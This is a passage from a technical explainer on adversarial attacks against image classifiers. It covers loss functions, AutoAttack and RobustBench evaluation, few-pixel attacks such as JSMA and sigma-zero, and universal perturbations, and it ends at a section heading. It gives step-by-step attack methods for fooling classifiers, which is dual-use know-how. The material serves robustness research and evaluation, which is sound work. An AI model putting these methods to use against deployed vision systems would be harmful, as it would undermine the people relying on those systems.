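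The constant c multiplies the loss, whereas in the L-BFGS formula it multiplied the distance, so a larger c puts more weight on reaching the label. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and always succeeded with c above 1 but found images farther from the original. The attacker therefore runs a binary search, lowering c after a success and raising it after a failure. In their comparison of loss functions, Carlini and Wagner ran 10,000 optimisation steps for each of 20 values of c, or 200,000 steps per image.

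The resulting perturbations can be so small that rounding the pixels to the 256 levels of an image file undoes some of them. The attack then adjusts individual pixels by one level at a time until it succeeds again.

### Why the logit margin works better than cross-entropy

Carlini and Wagner compared seven choices of f on 1,000 MNIST examples. With random targets, the logit margin produced an average ℓ2 distance of 3.47, against 4.35 for cross-entropy. One reason is that the margin term is zero once the target's logit is the largest, so the optimiser can then improve only by moving back towards the original. The cross-entropy is still 0.69 when the target ties with one rival, and it keeps falling as the target's probability rises. The optimiser therefore keeps adding distance to gain confidence that the attacker does not need.

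Carlini and Wagner's own explanation is that no single value of c works throughout the search. Along the line from an image to its adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost linearly, so its softmax probability follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at first and then steep. When f depended directly on this probability, c had to be about a million on average before the optimiser moved at all, and this was far too large once the curve steepened. Three losses of this kind found an adversarial example for only 44% to 55% of the images. The explanation fits cross-entropy less well, because its logarithm removes most of the flatness at the start.

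In an untargeted attack, cross-entropy has a more serious problem. Its gradient with respect to the image is

−(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ

where p_y and z_y are the probability and logit of the correct class, and the sum covers the other classes. When the network is almost certain, 1 − p_y and every pᵢ are close to zero, and so is the gradient. PGD uses only the signs, so a small gradient does no harm until rounding errors affect it. If the correct logit leads by 120, however, the other probabilities are about 10⁻⁵², too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to represent. The computer stores zero, and the attack has no direction to follow.

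A defence can cause this by accident. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 changes no predicted label and removes no adversarial example, but it can reduce the computed gradient to zero, which is a form of gradient masking. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 81.3%. Under 100 steps of PGD, its accuracy was 79.1% when the attack used cross-entropy loss and 40.1% when it used the logit margin.

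Testers can detect some of these failures by raising the budget to the whole pixel range. The attacker can then replace any image with any other, so a working attack must reduce accuracy to zero. When *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on voting systems, applied this check to a ResNet-20, a momentum version of the iterative attack using cross-entropy loss still left accuracy at 16%.

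### AutoAttack

In most papers by 2020, researchers tested their defences with PGD and chose their own step size, number of steps and loss. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to remove these choices and presented it in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It combines four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds.

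| Attack | What it looks for | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Any wrong label within the budget | 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD with a logit ratio | Each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, within the budget | 9 × 100 steps |
| FAB | The smallest perturbation that reaches each of those nine classes | 9 × 100 steps |
| Square Attack | Any wrong label within the budget, without using gradients | 5,000 queries |

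Auto-PGD is PGD with momentum and an automatic step size. It starts with a step of 2ε, which lets it explore the whole permitted region. In a 100-step run, it reviews its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, and halves the step size in either of two cases:

- Fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last review raised the loss.
- The previous review left the step size unchanged, and the best loss has not improved since.

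After halving the step, it restarts from the best image found so far. In the two-pixel example, a alternates between 3 and 6 when the step is fixed at 3. Restarting from a = 3 with a step of 0.75 gives a = 3.75 and raises the loss by 16.19, almost the maximum of 16.25.

The second attack replaces cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio. In its untargeted form, the loss is

−(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

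If the correct class has a logit of 10 and the next two classes have 7 and 4, the loss is −3/6 = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 does not change the loss, so a defence cannot weaken this attack by rescaling its outputs. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant with the same property.

Croce and Hein measured the two changes separately on 43 models. With cross-entropy, average robust accuracy was 54.8% under the best fixed-step PGD and 54.0% under Auto-PGD. With the logit ratio, the figures were 50.5% and 48.5%, so the choice of loss mattered more than the step size.

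*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) introduced FAB. At each step, FAB treats the boundary between the correct class and the target class as approximately flat and moves towards it while staying close to the original image. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help the attack, so gradient masking does not affect it.

These differences matter because every component fails on some model. On one defence, Auto-PGD left 89.5% robust accuracy with cross-entropy but 0% with the logit-ratio loss. On another, FAB found no adversarial examples and the logit-ratio attack left 32.3% accuracy, but Square Attack reduced it to 20.4% and the four attacks together to 18.5%. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was more than 10 percentage points below the published figure for 13 of the 49 deterministic models in the study, and more than 30 points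 below for eight. For randomised defences, Auto-PGD averages 20 gradients at each step, and it gave accuracy below the published figure for all nine such models.

### The RobustBench protocol

A fixed test makes results from different papers comparable. RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every model it lists, with the same budgets for each dataset. Croce and colleagues generally exclude models with random outputs, gradients that are mostly zero, or an optimisation loop inside the classifier, because these features can hinder an attack without making the model more robust. If someone finds a stronger attack on a listed model, the leaderboard can record the lower accuracy. AutoAttack was still RobustBench's standard tool in September 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

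Results from other protocols can differ considerably. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a CIFAR-10 model has 51.3% robust accuracy under 50 steps of PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack. Smaller changes to the standard protocol have less effect. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omitted FAB and cut the number of steps from 100 to 40 to save computation, which raised its robust accuracies about half a percentage point above those on the leaderboard.

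The software also affects the result. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attacks on nine networks, limiting each to the same number of forward and backward passes. Its optimality score measures how close an attack comes to the best result that all the attacks together achieved, across a range of perturbation budgets. Auto-PGD was among the best attacks, scoring 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library, but an attack with the same name scored 26% in another. A tester using the second version could greatly overestimate a model's robustness.

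AutoAttack is also too strong to rank ordinary networks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, found that AutoAttack reduced nearly all undefended models to below 10% accuracy, and used a weaker combination of FGSM and PGD to compare their robustness.

### Attacks that improve on AutoAttack

Some newer attacks are faster than AutoAttack but no stronger. Yu and colleagues keep cross-entropy but first divide all the logits by the gap between the two largest, then multiply them by a factor recomputed at each step to reduce rounding errors. An earlier version fixed this factor at 1, which kept the top two logits exactly 1 apart. No class could then have a probability above 73%, so the gradient did not vanish. With 100 steps, the newer version came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on 14 of 15 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255. On the best of them it measured 65.95% accuracy under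 attack, against 65.87% for AutoAttack, which by their count uses at least 4,900 iterations. It never gave a lower figure than AutoAttack, and on the remaining model it greatly overestimated accuracy, at 47.1% against 39.8%.

Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART*, a review of robustness testing, that the Margin Decomposition attack outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. The attack addresses cases where the gradient of one part of the loss is so large that it hides the direction given by the other part.

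The largest recent correction concerns a defence that adds dummy classes. A ten-class network of this kind has 20 outputs, a real and a dummy version of each class. It is trained to label clean images of cats "cat" and adversarial ones "dummy cat", and the classifier reports both as "cat". Suppose the logits for cat, dummy cat and dog are 5, 4 and 3. An ordinary attack lowers the cat logit until dummy cat is the largest. This counts as progress under the attack's objective, but the reported label is still "cat". To succeed, the attacker has to push the logits for both cat and dummy cat below that of some other class.

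Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, built an attack that does this. At each step it lowers both logits, giving more weight to the larger one. On a CIFAR-10 model at 8/255, robust accuracy was 58.6% under AutoAttack and 32.0% under the new attack with 100 steps. It fell to 29.5% with 1,000 steps and a range of target classes. On two other CIFAR-10 models with dummy classes, the new attack reduced robust accuracy from 50.2% to 39.8% and from 57.2% to 31.3%. On the first model, three steps of the new attack lowered accuracy more than the whole of AutoAttack did.

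## The Jacobian-based saliency map attack: large changes to a few pixels

Unlike FGSM and PGD, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) limits how many pixels change rather than how much each one changes. Papernot and colleagues introduced it in 2015 as a white-box, targeted attack. They expected it to be useful against malware detectors in particular, because an attacker cannot alter a program as freely as an image.

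### The forward derivative

JSMA first computes how every output of the network responds to every input. Papernot and colleagues call the resulting matrix the forward derivative, and its usual name in mathematics is the Jacobian. Its entry for class j and pixel i is

∂Fⱼ(x) / ∂xᵢ

where Fⱼ(x) is the network's output for class j. An MNIST classifier has ten classes and 784 pixels, so the matrix has 7,840 entries.

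The computation runs from the input to the output. It finds how each unit in the first layer responds to a pixel, combines these responses with the next layer's weights and the slopes of its non-linear functions, and repeats this step for each layer up to the last.

The loss gradient that FGSM uses has one number per pixel, while the Jacobian has ten. Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, use the chain rule to show that this gradient is a weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows. Summing the rows loses information, because two pixels can have the same loss gradient even though one raises the target's logit and the other lowers the logit of the correct class. JSMA keeps the rows separate, so it can distinguish these pixels.

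Papernot and colleagues illustrated the forward derivative with a tiny network that had learned the logical AND of two inputs, with all values rounded to 0 or 1. With the first input at 1, raising the second from 0.37 to 0.43 raised the output from 0.11 to 0.95. Both 0.37 and 0.43 round to 0, so the correct answer was still 0, but the network's answer changed to 1. The derivative with respect to the second input peaks sharply in this region and is close to zero when either input is near 0, so an attacker can use it to find where a small change has a large effect.

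### Scoring the pixels

The saliency map gives each pixel a score for how much it would help the attacker reach the target class t. For a pixel i that the attacker might brighten, let

- aᵢ be the derivative of the target's output, ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ, and
- bᵢ be the sum of the derivatives of all the other outputs.

The score is zero if aᵢ is negative or bᵢ is positive. Otherwise it is aᵢ · |bᵢ|.

The first condition excludes pixels that would lower the target's output. The second excludes pixels that would raise the other outputs overall, since the target's output has to exceed them. Multiplying the two effects favours pixels for which both are large. For example, a pixel with a = 4 and b = −4 scores 16, while one with a = 7.5 and b = −0.5 scores 3.75, although both raise the target's output by 8 units relative to the sum of the other outputs.

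To darken pixels instead, the attacker reverses both conditions, because a pixel that lowers the target's output when brightened will raise it when darkened.

Papernot and colleagues found that very few pixels met both conditions. They therefore scored pixels in pairs, adding the derivatives of the two pixels so that one could make up for a small flaw in the other. They write α for the pair's total effect on the target and β for its total effect on the other classes. Their example is the following pair:

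| | Effect on the target | Effect on the other classes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 5 | 0.1 | 0, because the other classes rise |
| Second pixel | −0.5 | −6 | 0, because the target falls |
| Both together | α = 4.5 | β = −5.9 | 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55 |

### The algorithm

The attacker chooses a target class, a step θ and a distortion limit Υ, which is the largest share of the pixels that the attack may change. It then repeats these steps:

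1. Compute the forward derivative at the current image.
2. Score every pair of pixels still in the search, and pick the pair with the highest score among those with α > 0 and β < 0.
3. Change both pixels by θ.
4. Remove from the search any pixel that has reached 0 or 1.
5. Stop if the network now gives the target label, if the image has reached the limit Υ, or if no pixels remain. Otherwise return to step 1.

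In most of their experiments, Papernot and colleagues used θ = +1, which turns each chosen pixel fully white in one step. The attack had to change more pixels when the steps were smaller. With Υ = 14.5%, it can run for up to 56 rounds on an MNIST image and change up to 112 pixels.

The search is greedy. It changes the best pair of pixels in each round and never restores a pixel, so a change that later turns out to be unnecessary still counts towards the total.

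### The MNIST experiment

Papernot and colleagues attacked LeNet, an early convolutional network for reading digits. They took 10,000 images each from the training, validation and test data and tried to make the network misread every image as each of the nine other digits, for 270,000 attempts in total. The attack succeeded in 97.10% of them. The successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784, and each took less than a second. Success rates on the three sets of images differed by less than 0.2 percentage points, so the network was about as vulnerable on images it had trained on as on new ones.

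Darkening pixels worked less well, with a success rate of 64.7% over 9,000 attempts. Papernot and colleagues suggest that darkening pixels leaves the network with less information for classifying the image. The attack also has far fewer pixels to choose from because most of an MNIST image is already black, which may contribute to the lower success rate.

Success also depended on the source and target digits. Images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard to turn into another digit, while images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy. As targets, 1 and 7 were very hard to reach and 0, 8 and 9 were easy. The team tracked the class probabilities during the attacks and found that the hard cases needed more changes than the easy ones to leave the original class, but about the same number to get from there to the target. They connected this with the network's greater confidence in some classes. That explains why some digits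 are hard to start from, but not why 1 is a hard target. A likely reason is that this version of the attack can only add ink, and a 1 contains very little.

The team could also predict the difficulty before running the attack by counting the pixel pairs with a positive score in the first saliency map. A low count went with a hard pair of digits.

### Could people still read the digits?

A few white pixels on a black background are easy to see, so Papernot and colleagues tested whether people could still read the altered digits. They recruited 349 participants through Mechanical Turk, an online service for small paid tasks. Participants named 95.3% of the original digits correctly. They named about 90% correctly when the attack had changed less than 14.29% of the pixels, and 71% when it had changed more.

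This threshold corresponds to 112 of the 784 pixels, the most that the attack could change at Υ = 14.5%. Nearly all of its successful examples were far below it. People also read the altered digits about as well as the originals when the changes to each pixel were smaller, with θ between −0.7 and +0.7. People could usually still read the digits, but the study did not test whether they noticed the alterations. JSMA's examples are therefore adversarial in a weaker sense than FGSM's invisible change to an ImageNet photograph.

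### The cost of comparing pairs

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of pixels. An MNIST image has about 307,000 pairs, and a CIFAR-10 image has about 4.7 million if each colour value counts separately. The ImageNet network Inception v3 takes 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 input values, and Carlini and Wagner calculated that searching all the pairs takes about 2³⁶ (69 billion) operations at every step. They found that JSMA could not run at this size, and that its success rate fell dramatically if they searched single pixels instead. They therefore recorded it as failing on every ImageNet image.

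Computing the forward derivative adds to the attack's running time. Sheatsley and colleagues note that this time is proportional to the number of inputs times the number of classes, and they say researchers have largely overlooked it. For Inception v3 with 1,000 classes, the forward derivative is a matrix with 268 million entries.

### Logits or softmax outputs

The outputs Fⱼ in the saliency map can be the logits or the softmax probabilities. Papernot and colleagues used the logits in the 2015 experiments, because the softmax produced extreme derivatives that made the saliency maps less accurate. In later work on a defence, they used the softmax outputs. Carlini and Wagner call the logit version JSMA-Z and the softmax version JSMA-F.

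The score works differently with softmax outputs than with logits. Softmax outputs always add up to 1, so whatever the target gains, the other classes lose, and β always equals −α. The score is then α², and the best pair is the two pixels with the largest target derivatives, which a program could find without comparing pairs. Logits have no fixed sum, so a pixel can raise all of them at once. The second condition and the pair search are therefore useful only with logits.

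Carlini and Wagner point out that the logit version has its own weakness, because it treats a change in any logit as equally important. For example, changing a pixel might raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit from −100 to −85. The second change has no practical effect, because that class's probability remains close to zero. But if the other logits stay the same, β is +15, so the attack rejects a very useful pixel.

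Results differ on whether the softmax or the logit version needs fewer changes. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, attacked networks trained to copy the outputs of an ordinary network, a kind of training that gave little protection by itself. The softmax version changed an average of 17.9 values on MNIST and 15.5 on CIFAR-10, compared with 52.0 and 42.2 for the logit version. In Carlini and Wagner's tests with random targets, the softmax version needed somewhat fewer changes than the logit version on MNIST but almost twice as many on CIFAR-10.

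### Maximal JSMA

The original attack requires the attacker to choose a target class and decide in advance whether to brighten or darken pixels. Wiyatno and Xu removed both requirements. Their non-targeted version looks for pixels that lower the output of the correct class and stops once the network gives any wrong label. Their Maximal JSMA scores every pair of pixels for every class, for both brightening and darkening, then makes the change with the highest score. It might darken two pixels in one round to weaken the correct class, then brighten two others in the next to strengthen a wrong one. It records earlier changes to avoid switching a pixel back and forth.

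Maximal JSMA fooled the MNIST network on every image it had originally labelled correctly, changing an average of 14.9 pixels. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 99.9% of such images, changing an average of 17.4 values. The targeted version sometimes changed fewer values, but Wiyatno and Xu gave it an advantage by running it against each target and counting only the easiest one. A single run of the maximal version came close to that result.

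Wiyatno and Xu also tried smaller steps, setting θ = 0.1 and letting no pixel change by more than 0.5. On MNIST, the average number of changed pixels rose from 14.9 to 31.5, but the ℓ2 length of the perturbation fell from 3.04 to 1.71. An attacker who wants a less visible change may therefore prefer to change more pixels by smaller amounts.

### Removing pixels instead of adding them

Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack of 2016 reverses JSMA's procedure. JSMA begins with no changed pixels and adds them. The newer attack allows every pixel to change at first, then removes pixels from the allowed set:

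1. Run the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack, changing only the allowed pixels.
2. For each pixel, multiply its change by the gradient of the attack's logit margin, to estimate how much that pixel contributes to reaching the target.
3. Restore the pixel that contributes least to its original value and exclude it from then on.
4. Repeat until the ℓ2 attack fails. The last successful image is the result.

Both factors in step 2 matter. Suppose one pixel has changed by 0.5 and lowers the margin by 0.1 per unit of change, while another has changed by 0.1 and lowers it by 2 per unit. Their contributions are 0.05 and 0.2, so the attack restores the first pixel even though it changed more. When Carlini and Wagner instead restored the pixel with the smallest change, the final images had about 1.5 times as many altered pixels.

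This attack can brighten some pixels, darken others and give each one an intermediate value. Each time it excludes a pixel, it recalculates the values of the remaining ones, starting from the previous solution to save time. It still does not guarantee the smallest possible set of changed pixels, because it never readmits an excluded pixel.

Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack always succeeded in their tests and changed far fewer pixels than JSMA. On CIFAR-10 with random targets, it changed 13 pixels, while the logit version of JSMA changed 58. Their attack took two to ten times as long as their optimised version of JSMA. It was also the first published ℓ0 attack to produce chosen labels on ImageNet, where it changed 410 pixels on average for a random target, less than half a percent of the image.

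Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack also cast doubt on one of the 2015 findings. Papernot and colleagues had started from a black image and used JSMA to produce each digit. The results for 0, 2, 3 and 5 clearly looked like those digits, which suggested that the saliency map found the features that define a class. Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their own attack and got no recognisable digits, so the network evidently did not need one to assign the label.

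### Few-pixel attacks with a fixed budget

PGD does not adapt easily to an ℓ0 budget because the set of permitted perturbations is not convex, meaning that a straight line between two permitted perturbations can leave the set. For example, if an attacker may change only one pixel, changing either the first or the second is allowed, but the average of those two perturbations changes both pixels and breaks the limit.

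Croce and Hein tried the direct approach in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019), projecting the image back into the permitted set after each gradient step. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, found that this method often gets stuck at a local maximum. They separated the choice of pixels from the choice of their values. Their attack keeps two lists:

- a proposed change for every pixel, which it updates with the sign of the gradient, as PGD does;
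- a score for every pixel, which it also updates by gradient steps.

At each step, the attack applies the proposed changes only to the k pixels with the highest scores, so the score of a pixel outside this group can rise gradually until the pixel enters it. If the chosen pixels stay the same for three steps without success, the attack resets all the scores to new random values.

Zhong and Liu also built Sparse-AutoAttack, which combines two versions of Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS, a black-box attack that swaps pixels at random and keeps the swaps that help the attack. By changing 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, Sparse-AutoAttack reduced an undefended network's accuracy from 93.9% to zero. It also worked against networks that other researchers had trained to resist small changes to many pixels. Accuracy fell from 92.4% to 5.9% for a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, and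 from 95.2% to 10.2% for one trained against ℓ2 attacks at 0.5. On 500 photographs from a 100-class version of ImageNet, changing 200 pixels per image reduced an undefended network's accuracy from 83.0% to zero.

The changed pixels can be clustered. When Zhong and Liu confined them to two 3 × 3-pixel squares, the combined attack still reduced the accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 network to 1.7%.

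### σ-zero and the smallest number of changes

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, returned to the search for the smallest perturbation that works. The ℓ0 norm gives an optimiser no slope to follow, because a change of 0.001 counts as much as a change of 1. Their attack replaces the count with a smooth approximation:

Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

Here δᵢ is the change to value i, and σ is 0.001. A change of 0.5 contributes 0.996 to the sum, almost a full count, while a change of 0.01 contributes only 0.09. Since the formula is smooth, gradient descent can reduce it together with the logit margin.

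On its own, this leaves many tiny changes that are not exactly zero. After every step, σ-zero sets all changes below a threshold, initially 0.3, to zero. It then raises the threshold if the image still fools the network and lowers it if not. Unlike the Carlini–Wagner attack, σ-zero does not require the attacker to search for a constant c.

With 1,000 steps per image, the attack fooled every network on every image. The table gives the median number of changed values, counting each pixel's three colour values separately.

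| Network | Values per image | Median changed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two networks trained against ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks | 784 | 16 and 9 |
| CIFAR-10, a defended network | 3,072 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, the most resistant network in the main comparison | 3,072 | 32 |
| ImageNet, undefended ResNet-18 | about 150,000 | 5 |
| ImageNet, a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks | about 150,000 | 23 |

These medians include images that the network misclassified before any attack, which need no changes. Including them lowers the ImageNet figures in particular, because networks make more mistakes there.

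Cinà and colleagues also compared σ-zero with Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS at fixed budgets, and σ-zero had the highest success rate in 17 of 18 configurations. By contrast, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports that on defended CIFAR-10 networks, σ-zero left at least 1.8 times as many images correctly labelled as Sparse-AutoAttack did. The two comparisons measured different things. The 2026 tests limited the number of pixels changed, so changing all three colour values of a pixel counted as one change, whereas σ-zero tries to minimise the number of separate values changed. Sparse-AutoAttack also ran for 10,000 iterations per component, ten times as many as Sparse-PGD had in the earlier comparison.

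### When the gradient misjudges a whole pixel

JSMA, Sparse-PGD and σ-zero all use gradients to choose pixels. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but these attacks often move a pixel across most of its range. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* bounds the resulting error. For a greyscale pixel, the true change in the logit margin can differ from the predicted change by up to λ/2, where λ is the largest rate at which the gradient can change as the pixel moves. If λ is 2, a predicted improvement of 0.8 could be a deterioration of 0.2.

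The errors are large in practice. Midway through attacks on nine defended CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation between the predicted and true effects of adding a pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28. On ImageNet networks, the correlation was between −0.21 and 0.04, and on two of them the pixels that the gradient ranked highest made the attack worse on average.

Sparse-PGD accepts every step, even one that makes the attack worse. This matters most on two networks that Zhong and Liu trained against Sparse-PGD, where the gradient's ranking of pixels was misleading. Sparse-PGD left the networks' robust accuracy at 75% to 84%, while the random swaps of Sparse-RS reduced it to between 35% and 61%.

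A simplified calculation in the 2026 paper shows why accepting only improvements makes such a difference. Suppose that 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are useful, and the attack needs ten of them among the 20 it may change. If the gradient carries no information, an attack that accepts every step would succeed on average at most once in about 70 million steps, while one that tries random swaps and keeps only the improvements would need about 300 steps on average.

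The paper's own attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), combines the two approaches. It keeps a set of k changed pixels and proposes random swaps, favouring pixels that the gradient ranks highly. It sets each new pixel's colour values to 0 or 1 according to the sign of the gradient. It then runs the network on the new image and keeps the swap only if the loss improves. The attack excludes rejected pixels until it accepts another swap, so that a misleading gradient doesn't make it propose the same few pixels repeatedly.

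The comparison covered 18 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In 17 of them, GRS was stronger than Sparse-AutoAttack or within one percentage point of it, and in eight it was significantly stronger. It needed less than half of the ensemble's maximum computation. Accepting only the swaps that improved the attack was by far the most important part of the design. When GRS accepted every proposed swap instead, robust accuracy was 9 to 29 points higher.

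## Universal perturbations: one pattern that fools a network on most images

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for every image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern, computed once, that changes a network's label on most of the images it is added to. The attacker needs the network's weights and some sample images to compute the pattern, but can then add it to new images without knowing them in advance. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed in 2016 that such patterns exist for ImageNet classifiers and are hard to see.

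They set two conditions for a pattern v:

1. ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ
2. P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

Here k(x) is the label the network gives image x, ξ is the perturbation budget in the chosen norm, and P is the probability over natural images drawn at random. The second condition sets a minimum fooling ratio. If δ is 0.2, the pattern must change the label of at least 80% of images. Neither condition depends on the correct label, so the attacker can use unlabelled sample images.

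### DeepFool: a short step to the boundary

The 2016 algorithm builds its pattern from many small steps, each pushing one image just over the boundary between two labels. It computes these steps with DeepFool, an attack the same group had published a year earlier.

DeepFool is easiest to follow for a linear classifier with two classes, whose label depends on whether the score f(x) = w·x + b is positive or negative. The boundary is flat, and the shortest way to reach it is to move at right angles to it:

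r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖ is the ℓ2 norm of w. If w = (3, 4) and the score is 10, the step is −10/25 × (3, 4) = (−1.2, −1.6). Its length is 2, which is the distance from the image to the boundary.

A neural network's decision boundary is curved, so DeepFool replaces the score with its straight-line approximation at the current image, steps to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. The steps often end exactly on the boundary, so DeepFool multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02 to move the image across.

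With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each rival class. It divides the gap between the current class's logit and the rival's by the ℓ2 length of the difference between their gradients, then steps towards the class with the smallest result. Suppose a network labels an image "cat". The logit for dog is 2 lower and the gradient difference has length 4, so the estimated distance is 0.5. The logit for ship is 3 lower, but the gradient difference has length 10, so the estimated distance is 0.3, and DeepFool steps towards ship even though dog has the higher logit.

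DeepFool is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation, but it found smaller ones than earlier attacks did. On GoogLeNet, its perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's ℓ2 length, compared with 4.7% for FGSM. Part of this difference arises because FGSM used the same ε for every image, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of them. On a small MNIST network, DeepFool's perturbations were about a fifth smaller than those of L-BFGS, and each took 110 milliseconds to compute, compared with more than 4 seconds for L-BFGS.

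### Building the universal pattern

The algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through the sample images one at a time:

1. If v already changes the image's label, go to the next image.
2. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find a small extra step that takes x + v across the boundary, and add this step to v.
3. If v now exceeds the budget, project it back into the budget, as PGD does.

After each pass through the images, the algorithm measures the fooling ratio on them and stops if the ratio has reached 1 − δ.

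Suppose a pattern has only two values, v₁ and v₂, and an ℓ2 budget of 4. Image A changes its label when v₁ ≥ 3, and image B when v₁ + v₂ ≥ 5. The first pass goes as follows, leaving out DeepFool's extra 2%:

| Step | v | Length | A fooled? | B fooled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | No | No |
| Shortest step for A | (3, 0) | 3 | Yes | No |
| Shortest step for B | (4, 1) | 4.12 | Yes | Yes |
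| Projection | (3.88, 0.97) | 4 | Yes | No |

The projection reduces v₁ + v₂ to 4.85, so B has its old label again and the algorithm needs more passes. The second pass ends at (3.87, 1.02), where the sum is 4.89. Each further pass closes about a quarter of the remaining gap, so v gets closer to fooling B but never does. Yet the pattern (3.5, 1.5) has a length of only 3.81 and fools both images.

The example shows why the algorithm is not guaranteed to converge, a weakness that Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Universal Adversarial Training*. With thousands of images, a step that helps with one image can also undo progress on another. In practice, the attacker sets 1 − δ below 100% and accepts the first pattern that reaches it.

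### Results on ImageNet

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed patterns from 10,000 training images, about ten per class, and tested them on the 50,000 validation images. They used two limits on the size of the patterns, an ℓ∞ norm of 10 and an ℓ2 norm of 2,000, both on the 0–255 pixel scale. The second limit is about 4% of the ℓ2 norm of an average image.

| Network | Fooling ratio, ℓ∞ = 10 | Fooling ratio, ℓ2 = 2,000 |
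|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 87.0% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 85.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 88.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 82.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 84.5% |

The fooling ratios on the validation images were within 2.4 percentage points of those on the images used to compute the patterns. The patterns therefore work because of properties that natural images share, rather than quirks of that particular sample.

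These percentages include label changes on images that the networks had already misclassified. There were many such images, since CaffeNet's error rate on clean images was 42.6% in the DeepFool experiments. Shafahi and colleagues therefore prefer to report accuracy under attack.

With only 500 images, one for every two classes, the algorithm still produced a pattern that fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation images. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023) repeated the test in *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* and got a lower rate for GoogLeNet, 16.6%, and an average of 28.7% over five networks.

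One network has many universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the algorithm five times on GoogLeNet, shuffling the sample images each time. The resulting patterns looked alike, but the cosine similarity between any two was at most 0.1, so they were nearly perpendicular. This variety is a problem for defenders. Fine-tuning a network on ten known patterns gave only limited protection against a newly computed one.

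The perturbed images tended to receive certain dominant labels. The team drew a graph with an arrow from each class to the label that most of its perturbed images received. For GoogLeNet, the graph split into separate groups, and nearly all the arrows in each group pointed to one label. The algorithm was not designed to target these labels. The team suggested that they occupy large regions of image space, which makes them easy to reach from many starting images.

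### Patterns that work on other networks

The patterns also transferred between networks. In this table, each row gives the network on which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a pattern, and each column gives the network on which they tested it. Every pattern had an ℓ∞ budget of 10.

| Computed on | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | CaffeNet | VGG-F | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.1% | 55.8% | 63.4% | 56.5% | 63.4% |
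| VGG-19 | 73.5% | 77.8% | 57.2% | 64.0% | 53.6% | 58.0% |
| CaffeNet | 39.9% | 39.9% | 93.3% | 74.0% | 47.7% | 48.0% |
| VGG-F | 42.1% | 42.1% | 71.8% | 93.7% | 48.4% | 47.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 39.2% | 39.8% | 43.8% | 46.2% | 78.9% | 45.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 47.0% | 45.5% | 46.3% | 46.3% | 50.5% | 84.0% |

The patterns transferred best between networks of similar design, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. The patterns computed on these two were the most useful against an unknown network, since each fooled every other network on more than half of the images.

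There are two reasons to read this table with caution. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018) object in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* that the attacker had sample images from the target networks' own training data, which a real black-box attacker may lack. The figures have also proved hard to reproduce. When Liu and colleagues ran the same algorithm on VGG-16, the pattern fooled GoogLeNet on 33.5% of images and ResNet-152 on 29.4%, about half the original figures.

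### Why one pattern fits most images

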